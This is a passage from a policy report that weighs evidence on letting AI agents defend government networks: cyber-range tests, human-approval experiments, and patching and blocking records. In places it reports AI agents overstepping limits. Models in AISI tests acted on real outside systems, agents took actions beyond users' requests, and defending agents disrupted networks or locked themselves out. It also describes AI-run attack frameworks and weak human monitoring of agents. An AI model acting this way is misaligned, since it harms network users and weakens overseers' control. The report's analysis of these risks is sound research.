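On a more realistic company network with no defender, the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines in about four hours. When a second copy of Opus 4.6 defended the network, the attacker took over six machines in twelve hours, but it still gained control of the accounts for the whole network. The defender had changed the users' passwords but left the default ones on the monitoring system. When Alias Robotics' smaller model defended, it noticed the attacker within about 20 minutes, compared with two hours for Opus 4.6. Four hours in, the smaller model changed the login settings on its own machine and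 locked itself out, and the attacker again took over 11 machines.

The defenders did best on a network modelled on a health provider and a government agency, where the attacker took over no machines against either of them. With no defender present, the attacker had eventually taken over every machine, but this took about 48 hours over five sessions, and it took only three machines in its first four-hour session. The defended sessions were much shorter, at about seven hours and five hours. The smaller defending model also put its firewall rules on its own machine instead of on the network's firewalls, so the network's existing strong passwords probably provided most of the protection.

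These tests give some reason to think that an active defender slows an AI attacker down. They don't show by how much in general, because Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report one defended session for each model on each of the two realistic networks. The defenders also had a 30-minute head start, and the attacker was easier to detect because it was noisy even when told to be stealthy.

### Counting the disruption

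Researchers who train defensive programs in simulators have long penalized them for disruption, because otherwise a program soon learns to shut everything down. The best-known examples are the CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions to defend a simulated network. In the fourth challenge, a defender loses points whenever it restores a machine, to account for the time the machine is out of use.

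The November 2026 audit *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* found that the contest's published reward tables omit this penalty. The rules also require a defending agent to finish one action before starting another, but the simulator doesn't enforce this. Two programs' scores may therefore differ because of how they handle this quirk of the simulator. CAGE was useful for developing training methods, but its scores are poor evidence of what would happen on a government network.

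The most informative test of containment so far took place on a Swedish military cyber range. For *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) built a network of 37 virtual machines and ran 134 two-hour sessions on it. Simulated staff sent emails, opened files and used internal websites while an automated attacker tried to take over machines. A defender could switch a machine off or disconnect it from other parts of the network.

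They charged the defender for both kinds of harm. Each machine had a rating from 1 to 5 for how important it was to keep it available, and further ratings for the secrecy and integrity of its data. The defender paid for every machine the attacker held, for as long as the attacker held it, and for every machine it had shut down itself. Cutting a machine off cost half as much as switching it off. The average costs with simulated staff present were:

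| Defender | Broad attack: total cost | Part due to disruption | Narrow attack: total cost | Part due to disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,875 | 0 | 2,883 | 0 |
| Fixed rule (act on every alert) | 12,157 | 10,107 | 9,525 | 8,046 |
| Trained agent | 14,270 | 12,456 | 13,205 | 11,770 |
| Agent trained with false and missing alerts | 8,597 | 5,565 | 5,812 | 4,157 |
| Human operators | 2,875 | 1,069 | 2,956 | 815 |

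Of the automated defenders, the trained agent was the best at stopping attacks. Against the broad attack, it cut the harm done by the attacker from 10,875 to about 1,800. But it shut down so many harmless machines that it had the highest total cost of any defender. A test that counted only stopped attacks would have ranked it first. Training a second agent with false and missing alerts made it more cautious and roughly halved the disruption.

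Against the narrow attack, which threatened few valuable machines, doing nothing beat every automated defender. By my calculation from these figures, the best defender would be worth using only if the harm from the attack counted for about 3.4 times as much. The ratings behind this result came from outside the research team, which thanks staff at Sweden's defence procurement agency for them. An agency that cared more about secrecy than availability could run the same test and reasonably choose a different defender.

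The human operators did far better than the machines against the broad attack, mainly because they recognised false alarms. But there were only five operators, two facing the broad attack and three the narrow one, and they had one job for two hours, which is easier than watching a quiet network all night. The automated defenders were also small programs trained in a simulator, without a language model's general knowledge of what office software does. A frontier model might recognise many of the false alarms that these programs treated as attacks. As far as I know, nobody has published a test that has a frontier model defend a network with simulated users and measures the disruption it causes.

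For several rounds, Nyberg and colleagues credited their agents with stopping an attacking program that was malfunctioning. They discovered the fault only when they saw that the program also failed in the do-nothing comparison, where there was no defence. A supplier's claim that its agent stopped every attack means little unless the supplier also reports what happened without the agent.

### What a range leaves out

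The Swedish range restored its network to the same saved state before every session, so mistakes did not carry over. It also had an up-to-date inventory that the defending programs could read. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave their defenders a full description of the network and the administrator passwords for every machine. A real ministry may have a server with no current documentation, in which case an agent could not look up what would stop working if it isolated that server.

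Dependencies between systems are particularly hard to reproduce in tests. In the Swedish scoring, the penalty for shutting down a database server was that server's own rating, with nothing added for the applications that read from it. The payroll server's rating also stayed the same throughout, although in a ministry an outage the day before payday is much worse than one the day after. Nyberg and colleagues acknowledge that a single penalty figure may not reflect what users and operators need.

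The Swedish machines all ran Windows or Linux and accepted the same two commands, so the test didn't cover the older and more varied equipment that water companies and power plants use. CSIS, a Washington think tank, expects in its July 2026 report *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* that protecting such equipment will take some custom-made solutions. It also notes that the strongest results for defensive AI still come from controlled or pilot settings.

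Actions had unexpected effects even on a network that the researchers had built themselves. The first version of the command to cut off a machine also stopped its alerts, so the defender could no longer see what was happening on it. The researchers dropped a command to delete user accounts because deleting the main account broke the machine. Some commands failed to run, but the agent assumed they had worked, and the simulated staff switched machines back on until the researchers stopped them. The machine through which the attacker entered had no monitoring software for the whole experiment, and nobody noticed. A ministry with thousands of machines should expect many more such problems than this laboratory network of 37.

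Ranges also contain far more attacks than real networks do. Every defended session in these three studies included an intruder, but on most days most ministry servers are not under attack. With the same detection software, p would be lower in the ministry, and a larger share of the agent's actions would be wrongful.

Making tests more realistic also creates risks. In tests in July 2026, AISI deliberately gave models access to the open internet, and some of them acted on real outside systems.

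### Which tasks the tests support delegating

The evidence is strong enough to let agents search for flaws and wrong settings without approval of each step, as long as they work on copies of the code or system. Agents have found real flaws in large programs, another program can check the proof, and a mistaken finding mostly wastes somebody's time. The evidence also supports letting agents write and test patches, particularly for Java programs. It doesn't support letting them install those patches on live services unsupervised, because none of these tests measured how doing so affected users.

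Less evidence supports using AI to investigate alerts, but an agent that can only read records can do little direct damage. A government could reasonably let such an agent investigate alerts before it has good accuracy figures, provided somebody checks a sample of the alerts the agent dismisses.

In tests of live containment, an agent could sometimes stop an intruder within about a minute of an alarm. The tests don't show that it can do so without unacceptable disruption, and in the one study here that measured disruption on a working network, the automated defenders performed badly. I think live trials on office machines could still be justified, because an agent could make many mistakes there and still be useful, and the trials would produce the missing figures on disruption.

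The case is much weaker for actions that affect a whole network at once, such as changing every firewall or resetting every password. Agents in these tests made servers unreachable and locked themselves out. None of these containment tests included industrial equipment, so there is no comparable evidence for it.

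## Experiments and surveys on human supervision and public acceptance

The usual safeguard against an AI agent shutting down the wrong server is to require a person to approve the action first. This reduces errors only if the person blocks mistaken actions and approves justified ones. The earlier calculation of when to act assumed that reviewers dismiss 20% of real attacks and confirm 10% of false alarms. In most experiments people did worse than this, especially when they saw the AI's opinion first or had many requests to review.

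### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

People may accept a machine's advice too readily (automation bias) or reject advice that deserves trust (algorithm aversion). Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, illustrate automation bias with the Patriot missile, whose automated system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones contributed to two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, illustrate algorithm aversion with the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew overruled a combat system that had correctly identified the plane as civilian.

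In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person saw ten pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random. They changed their answer 23% of the time. When the advice was attributed to the AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most.

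Horowitz and Kahn's measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so the peak in the middle does not necessarily show, as they suggest, that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, which had no time limit. That is hardly better than tossing a coin, so many of them had good reason to take advice.

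Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier study who had attended university. This time they separated good advice from bad and used only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the answer. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. Counting only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimates are about 8% and 18%, after adjusting for differences such as skill in the practice rounds.

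Military training is a plausible explanation, but the experiment can't separate it from whatever else distinguishes people who join the army. The cadets also took part three years after the public, when AI was more familiar.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this probably overstates their distrust. The number of trials roughly matches a count of every easier round with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. People who kept a right answer after the AI confirmed it may therefore have been counted as rejecting its advice.

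The design tested only whether people act on wrong advice. It could not test whether they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, which is how a defender would miss an intrusion that an agent had dismissed.

### Security analysts who work with AI

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a trial at Microsoft that tested this kind of error on 167 professional security analysts. They sorted emails that Microsoft employees had reported as possible phishing, meaning messages that trick people into giving away passwords or running malicious software. One group worked without AI. Another saw the verdicts and reasons of Microsoft's AI agent, and knew that about 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. Each analyst's 25 emails included one attack that the agent called safe and one harmless email that it called malicious.

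| | Without AI | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised an attack that the agent also recognised | 82% | 88% |
| Missed an attack that the agent called safe | 17% | 46% |
| Cleared a harmless email that the agent also cleared | 65% | 86% |
| Condemned a harmless email that the agent called malicious | 48% | 54% |

Only the second and third differences are statistically significant. The agent made analysts better at clearing harmless mail and much worse at catching the attacks it had missed. Bono concludes that showing people the emails the agent has judged safe has little benefit. In the trial's headline result, analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those without it, and most of that gain came from skipping the emails judged safe.

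However, the analysts still caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had called safe, all of which would have got through without review. Whether that justifies the extra hours depends on how often the agent misses an attack and how much harm a missed attack does. The agent's real mistakes may also be harder to spot than the ones in the study, which Bono created by reversing the agent's verdict on emails it had judged correctly.

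The last row of the table is more worrying for containment. Analysts mistook about half of these harmless emails for attacks, whether or not they saw the agent's verdict. If the people approving containment did no better, they would stop only about half of an agent's wrongful actions. The pay scheme may explain some of this, since analysts earned four points for recognising an attack and one for clearing a harmless email. Government staff who expect more blame for an outage than for a missed intrusion may instead mistake real attacks for harmless activity.

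Analysts at one university showed a similar tendency. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, spent 14 months in the university's security centre and built an AI assistant that gathers evidence about an alert and drafts a report. They then examined 108 cases in which six experienced analysts used it. The analysts reused at least some of its text in 91% of cases, but accepted its verdict in only 67% and its recommended response in 69%. In the other 34 cases they deleted the action it proposed, and they never added one.

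Analysts disagreed with the assistant partly because they had local knowledge that its tools could not provide. The assistant labelled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of those 26 involved the same kind of network tunnel, which looks suspicious in isolation but is ordinary on a campus where students run their own devices.

The analysts also wanted evidence they could check quickly. They used the assistant on only three cases in its first four weeks. The researchers then added screenshots of the original sources to its reports, and the analysts used it on 105 cases over the next two months.

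This is more realistic evidence about supervision than an experiment with aircraft, but it can't show that the supervision worked, because there was no comparison group and nobody independently checked the analysts' verdicts. An analyst who deleted a recommendation might have prevented a wrongful action or ignored an intrusion.

### Approving hundreds of requests

The university analysts together used the assistant on about one case a day, but someone who must approve each step an agent takes may get hundreds of requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

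Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for approval before running a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. To test for carelessness, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and replaced one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check stopped 89% of the same commands.

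Adding the testers to the automated check would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The check missed 116 commands, and the testers stopped six of those, or about 5%. They stopped about 15% of the commands that the check would have stopped anyway. A human reviewer, like a second AI system, may fail in the same cases as the automated check.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because it was making the automated check the default in a product it sells. The testers also had none of their own work at risk. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

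People seem to pay more attention to a whole plan than to its separate steps. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual requests. Users may reject a plan only because they prefer a different one, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. It would still be worth testing whether an incident responder who approves one plan catches more mistakes than one who approves forty commands.

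Some users avoid requests to approve an AI agent's actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 paper on 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, found that problems with user review were a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions without being asked about each one. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the action would do to the files. For example, a request to run a script may not show what the script contains. The reports can show how supervision fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

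Reviewers can also miss errors even when they have time to look. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI agent whose code sometimes contained a hidden fault. The participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden faults. In 79% of the cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Participants readily noticed faults that made the program's automatic checks fail.

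A reviewer's confidence is therefore poor evidence that the review is working. Time spent on a task was a better guide, because participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes where they did not. Seeing a failure may also sharpen people's attention, though perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults in the task straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a faultless task came in between. These numbers are small, and the participants were not professional reviewers. An agency could run a similar test by planting known errors among an agent's requests and counting how many its staff catch.

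Reviewers do better with fewer and clearer requests. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading bank transactions to help plan a trip. People who approved each action separately blocked 59.6% of these unrequested actions. The result isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's, because the requests were in plain language and some of the unwanted actions were arguably helpful. But it suggests that human reviewers can do better than the very low figure in Anthropic's test.

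### When a person in the loop is a fiction

An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that much human supervision exists in name only. Reviewers add little unless they redo the AI's work, which leaves little point in using the AI. A reviewer who can't keep up slows the defence down without making it safer. The organisation can still name that person as the decision-maker, even though the people who built, tested and authorised the system made the important choices.

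The article's closest parallel to government cyber security is a case that didn't involve AI. ProPublica reported in 2025 that Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain US government cloud systems. American "digital escorts" made the changes for them, but the escorts were less skilled and often didn't understand what they were entering. The article also relies on reports that Israeli officers had no time to check the targets proposed by Lavender, an AI system used in Gaza. This example is weaker, because Kahn and colleagues think the initial reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong.

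Frontier models are also becoming harder to monitor, so reviewers may have less to go on when they judge what an agent is doing.

Reviewers don't have to either redo the work or approve it blindly, though, because checking a result is often much easier than producing it. The university analysts could confirm a finding from a screenshot without repeating the search. They also had information about their network that the assistant lacked. The article itself accepts that reviewers sometimes catch errors that an AI system is poorly placed to notice, and that people should keep reviewing the work where they do.

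Review is also worth more when nobody can undo the action. A person who stops only 14% of wrongful actions, as in Anthropic's test, would still save an average of £700,000 for every £5 million mistake an agent proposed, so even a poor reviewer is worth having if waiting costs less than that. This assumes that people are at least as careful with permanent actions as with others, and they may be more careful. In Yan's study, people who judged each action separately approved 88% of unrequested calls to an airport but only 35% of unrequested permanent deletions of an old file.

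These replies support requiring human approval for a small number of serious actions, but not every time the system isolates a laptop, because the volume would soon wear the reviewers out. The Cipher Brief proposes either slowing or narrowing the system until people can review its decisions, or admitting that the machine effectively decides and designing the controls to match. In the second case, responsibility would fall mainly on whoever set the pre-authorised limits.

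However, setting limits doesn't guarantee that anybody has made the decision. Yan had another group write standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which postponed the decision. When they were later asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group without rules. Overall, the share of overreach they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower. Writing rules may have made them feel protected, but Yan didn't test that explanation, and some participants weren't randomly assigned to this group. An official has more time and expertise than these participants did, but could just as easily leave all the difficult cases at "ask".

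If people stop approving each action, somebody has to check what the agent did. Ghanem predicts that checking a sample afterwards catches more errors, but an organisation can only do this if it keeps records. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, found that only 20% of developers logged or audited the agents' actions.

### What people say they would accept

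In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 and then surveyed 115 software practitioners who already use agents. Participants were generally comfortable giving agents limited, low-risk access, but were much more reluctant to let them handle sensitive data, use privileged access, take destructive actions or go beyond the assigned task.

Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. An agency therefore shouldn't treat a long record of approvals as proof that its staff are willing to let an AI agent act alone, because they may have stopped reading the requests.

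Army officer cadets are both more enthusiastic about AI and more wary of it than the public. Kahn and colleagues measured net agreement, the percentage who agree with a statement minus the percentage who disagree. Net agreement that AI has many beneficial uses was 88 points among cadets and 73 among the matched public. Net agreement with being worried about AI's dangers was 36 points among cadets and 16 among the public. The public tended to agree that AI is more accurate than humans, by 27 points, while the cadets tended slightly to disagree. The cadets' caution is consistent with their behaviour in the experiment. The comparison between the groups is imperfect because the public answered three years earlier.

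Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2023), in *Adopting AI*, surveyed 1,000 US adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020 about four uses of autonomous technology, including cyber defence. Respondents rated their support for each use from 1 (very unsupportive) to 4 (very supportive), with a midpoint of 2.5.

| Average support | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence | 2.57 | 2.36 |
| Surgery | 2.48 | 2.37 |
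| Vehicles | 2.35 | 2.41 |
| Weapons | 2.20 | 2.03 |

Autonomous cyber defence had the most support in 2018, but by 2020 it was roughly level with surgery and vehicles. People consistently supported it more than autonomous weapons, a difference Horowitz and colleagues link to ethical concerns and to films about dangerous machines. In 2020, respondents who knew and used AI the most were about 6% more supportive of autonomous cyber defence than those with the least experience.

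The gap in support between cyber defence and weapons disappeared when the question concerned highly important missions, with support in 2020 at 2.23 for cyber defence and 2.31 for weapons. So the public may not become more willing to delegate cyber defence just because a government says the stakes are high.

Both surveys predate today's AI agents, and opinion may have changed a good deal since. They also asked about cyber defence in general, so people who supported it may not have considered that an agent could shut down the benefits system the day before a payment.

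Stated support for delegation does not show that it is safe, since people can favour a system that fails or oppose one that works. People can also feel in control when they are not. Yan's participants reported similarly high control in every group, including the one that let through the most unwanted actions. Voters might likewise find a human approval step reassuring even if the approver stopped almost nothing.

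A survey can show which losses people would rather bear, information that the calculation of when to act can't provide. A government would learn more by asking claimants whether they would accept a payment two days late to reduce the chance of someone stealing their records than by asking whether they support autonomous cyber defence.

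## Records from live networks: attack speed, patching delays and existing automation

Whether a person has time to approve an action depends on how fast real attackers move. The best evidence of that speed comes from networks that attackers have broken into, because practice ranges and surveys can't measure it. Defenders usually have days or weeks to patch a flaw before an attacker uses it, but they may have only minutes to contain an intruder before the break-in spreads.

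### From first access to spread

The security company CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to move from the first machine to another on the same network. In its 2026 threat report, it put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes, down from 48 minutes in 2024, and the fastest at 27 seconds.

The earlier worked example assumed that attacks take an hour on average, so 39% of them finish during a half-hour review. If the average were 29 minutes, 64% would finish. That probably exaggerates the danger, because an intruder who has just reached a second machine may not have stolen or damaged anything yet. Even at 64%, the decision hardly changes. The break-even p, the chance of a real attack at which acting and waiting cost the same, falls from 6% to about 4% for the office server and from 86% to 80% for the grid controller. If every attack finished before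 the review did, it would still be 71% for the controller. As long as a wrongful disconnection costs much more than the attack would, faster attacks don't justify disconnecting the controller on weak evidence.

Canadian officials handled incidents in which attackers gained privileged access to a target's cloud systems less than three hours after choosing the target, according to Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*. A half-hour review could stop an attack like that if an alert came early enough, but not if the reviewer only read the alert the next morning. For some agencies, a night shift may be a realistic alternative to delegation.

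These figures may not describe a typical government network. CrowdStrike can time an intrusion only where it has good records of the intruder's movements, and many older government systems have no detection software. Its average also includes criminals, who often hurry. Spies may prefer to stay unnoticed, and the intruders in the 2024 federal case were inside the network for three weeks. The Canadian figure comes from particular incidents and isn't an average.

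### The rise in AI-run attacks in autumn 2026

On 30 November 2026, CISA warned about "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that use AI agents to carry out stages of an attack. Artex and Cairn are two of the best known. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. A spokesperson declined to tell Greig how many federal agencies the attacks had affected.

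Six days earlier, the NCSC had reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) noted that some attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold for later.

Both agencies find that attackers are using familiar methods at a new speed and scale. CISA says the frameworks let attackers target more organisations by more routes, using the same techniques against the same flaws. The NCSC adds that the frameworks search exhaustively, learn from failure immediately and cost little to run.

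Neither warning gives a rate. The NCSC describes the frameworks as noisy and easy to detect, so part of the rise could come from defenders learning to recognise them, while quieter attacks go uncounted. But other evidence suggests a real increase. Greig reported that incident response firms had told Reuters they saw 30% to 100% more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier. Those firms see only the victims who call them, and the figure covers all breaches, whether or not the attacker used AI.

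The methods also may not always be familiar. Amazon reported that Chinese hackers had allegedly used Cairn to find a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, while breaking into several Asian universities. Quick patching can't stop such an attack, because no patch exists yet.

I think the number of attacks is a stronger reason for governments to delegate than the speed of attacks. Suppose an agency always has one analyst on duty and checks 48 alerts a day, at half an hour each. If alerts rose by 30%, the agency would fall behind by about seven hours of work every day, and the review time, T, would keep growing until it hired more staff or let a program handle some of the alerts. CISA's alert recommends a step short of delegation, in which agencies name people who may carry out preapproved and tested containment actions. This removes the delay of seeking permission,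 but somebody still has to read each alert.

### How long flaws stay open

Estimates of how quickly attackers exploit new flaws are less reliable than headlines suggest. Heaton (2026), in *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it*, quotes figures from Checkmarx, a software security company. Checkmarx puts the median time from disclosure to exploitation at 840 days in 2018 and under two days now.

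A comparison like this can exaggerate the change. If Checkmarx grouped flaws by the year of disclosure, recent ones were bound to look fast, because a flaw that became public this year can't yet have taken 840 days to exploit. The median also covers only flaws that somebody has exploited, and it normally runs to the first known attack anywhere in the world, so a particular agency may have longer before it is attacked. In the 2024 federal case, the intruders entered the first map server 11 days after the flaw became public.

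The records on patching are clearer, and they show that repairs are slow and often incomplete. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the exploited flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to Verizon's annual study of data breaches, which CISA officials quoted in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. According to Heaton, the median time to a full fix was 43 days, up from 32. About 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, making this the most common way in, ahead of stolen passwords, for the first time in the study's 19 years.

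Verizon's figures cover organisations in general. Federal agencies may do better because they must fix the catalogued flaws. An organisation may also count as not having fully fixed a flaw even if it has patched nearly all its machines.

The most useful missing figure for decisions about delegation is a breakdown of the 43 days by cause. An AI agent could save a lot of time if the delay came from finding the affected machines, writing up the change and waiting for a signature. It would save much less if the organisation was waiting for a quiet weekend to restart a system that people use every day, because patching sooner would require somebody to accept the interruption.

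### CISA's new deadlines

In June 2026 CISA issued a new directive, BOD 26-04, which binds civilian federal agencies. It replaced two older sets of patching rules. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases the deadline for each flaw on four criteria:

- **Exposure:** the affected system is open to the public internet.
- **Known exploitation:** the flaw is in CISA's catalogue.
- **Automation:** an attacker can automate every step of the attack.
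- **Total control:** a successful attacker takes over the whole system, as opposed to part of it.

InfusionPoints' *CISA BOD 26-04*, a consultancy's guide, reproduces the deadline for each of the 16 possible combinations. They reduce to four:

| Criteria the flaw meets | Deadline |
|---|---|
| None, or total control only | Next major upgrade |
| Exposure only, automation only, or automation and total control | 60 days |
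| Known exploitation only, or any other two | 14 days |
| Any three, or all four | 3 days |

If the flaw has a three-day deadline, is known to be exploited and gives total control, the agency must also check whether an attacker has already got in, because a patch doesn't remove an intruder.

The 2024 break-in shows how much the rating matters. The map server was open to the internet, and the flaw wasn't in CISA's catalogue until 15 July. If CISA had rated the flaw as automatable and as giving total control, the new rules would have required a patch within three days. Counting from 30 June, when the flaw became public, the deadline would have been 3 July, eight days before the first break-in. If CISA had rated it as giving only partial control, the deadline would have been 14 July, after the first server was breached but before the second.

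CISA publishes its answers on three of the criteria for every catalogued or newly numbered flaw, so each agency only has to work out whether its own system is exposed. CISA therefore decides most of how urgent a flaw is, although the agency still has to deal with the consequences if a hurried patch breaks a service. A program could easily apply the table, but the table only ranks the work, and an AI agent would need separate permission to install anything.

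Acting as fast as possible can also be a mistake. *CISA releases binding operational directive on prioritizing security updates based on risk*, from Inside Privacy, summarises the schedule that CISA's accompanying guidance sets for the most serious cases. Within two hours of a flaw entering the catalogue, staff should work out whether it needs the urgent response. They should collect evidence and then patch within 24 hours, begin containment between 6 and 24 hours, and report within 72. CISA warns against destroying evidence or alerting the intruder too early. An agent that immediately patched and restarted a server could erase traces in the server's memory that would have shown whether anyone had broken in.

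### Whether agencies have met them

Agencies don't have to meet the deadlines in every case until 7 December 2026, so there is no record of compliance yet. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, set the same date for its suppliers to adopt matching rules.

CISA believes agencies can manage the three-day deadline. CyberScoop reported that at one large agency CISA studied, only 1% of flaws fell under that deadline, and about 60% could wait for the next upgrade. One agency is a small sample, and even at 1%, an agency with 50,000 open flaws would have 500 to fix in three days. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and said he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet them.

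The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and notes that the guidance doesn't cover flaws with no available patch. The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities* reports that many agencies lack advanced cyber expertise of their own. CISA has offered to help with the checks for intruders.

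Enforcement is another weak point. The earlier directive made agencies report their progress but didn't penalise missed deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* that Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs asked who, after deep cuts to CISA's budget and staff, would make sure that agencies assess risks properly.

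Some deadlines are already shorter than three days. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that on 27 October CISA gave agencies two days to deal with exploited flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. If two-day orders become common, agencies will probably have to automate more of their patching, whatever they think of AI agents. Any compliance figures will leave out national security systems and some military and intelligence systems, which the directive doesn't cover.

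### Blocking that governments already automate

For years, governments have let programs block some attacks without human approval. In the United States, EINSTEIN monitors traffic between civilian federal agencies and the internet. Its early versions only recorded traffic and raised alerts. A later version, EINSTEIN 3 Accelerated, could also stop an agency's computers from reaching known malicious web addresses and filter out emails that matched known attacks. CISA has since moved web address blocking to a newer service.

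EINSTEIN's best-documented errors are missed attacks. In January 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, compared the system's detection patterns with 489 known flaws in five common programs. The patterns covered only 29 of them, or about 6%. Only 5 of the 23 agencies required to use EINSTEIN's blocking service were receiving it. The same weakness showed in 2020, when EINSTEIN, which looked for known threats, failed to detect intruders who entered federal networks through a corrupted update to SolarWinds' network management software.

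Britain's Active Cyber Defence programme, which began in 2016, is a collection of services mostly for public bodies. Protective DNS blocks users from connecting to sites on a list of malicious addresses. Email checks help mail companies reject forged government emails. A takedown service finds fraudulent websites and asks the companies hosting them to remove them, so those companies take the final action.

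These services work at a scale no team of people could match. In 2019 Protective DNS handled about 142 billion requests and blocked about 80 million, or one in 1,800. The NCSC reported that the median time a fake government website stayed online fell from 42 hours to 10 in the programme's first year. In *UK Active Cyber Defence*, an independent evaluation from King's College London, Stevens, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) found initial signs that the programme had reduced low-level cybercrime against government bodies and their users. They also stressed that the programme was purely defensive and that the NCSC could not force anyone to join. Low-level fraud is much easier to stop than a skilled intruder, so this success may not carry over to attacks like the one in 2024.

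I know of no published rate of wrongful blocks for either EINSTEIN or Protective DNS. This gap is serious because a legitimate address put on the blocklist by mistake would become unreachable for every department using the service. Staff can reverse such an error fairly easily by removing the address. Years of running these services support automating narrow, easily reversed blocks, but they are weak evidence about an AI agent, which chooses among several responses.

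Governments appear to give their AI systems less freedom than these older programs have. In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) looked for a defensive government AI system that acts on its own. Every publicly disclosed system they found only detected threats and raised alerts, and an analyst decided on each action. They therefore had to use a hypothetical system to test their framework on a defensive case.

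The finding is plausible, but it is a side remark in a paper about cyber weapons, and the researchers don't describe a systematic search. One of their three examples is Turbine, a US National Security Agency system better known from leaked documents as a tool for controlling hacked computers. Governments also keep some defences secret. Even so, without a public example, outsiders have no government record from which to estimate how often an AI agent would act wrongly.

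### Would ordinary security be enough?

Ordinary security practice could stop most of these attacks, so delegation to AI seems unnecessary. The NCSC said best practice can prevent "nearly everything" it has seen in the recent wave. Its *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations with old weaknesses that AI can now find. A government could spend its money on replacing old systems, closing unnecessary connections and requiring stronger logins, none of which needs an AI agent with power over the network.

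The earlier calculation gives this objection some support. Suppose a network has 100 alerts a day, 30 of them real, and better security prevents 27 of the real attacks. If the false alarms stayed the same, only 3 of the remaining 73 alerts would be real, or about 4%. For attacks that take an hour, that is below the 6% at which isolating an office server becomes worthwhile, so the agent should wait for a person. For attacks that take 29 minutes, isolating the server would be close to break-even. Good basic security can therefore remove much of the case for automatic containment, even on machines where a mistake does little harm.

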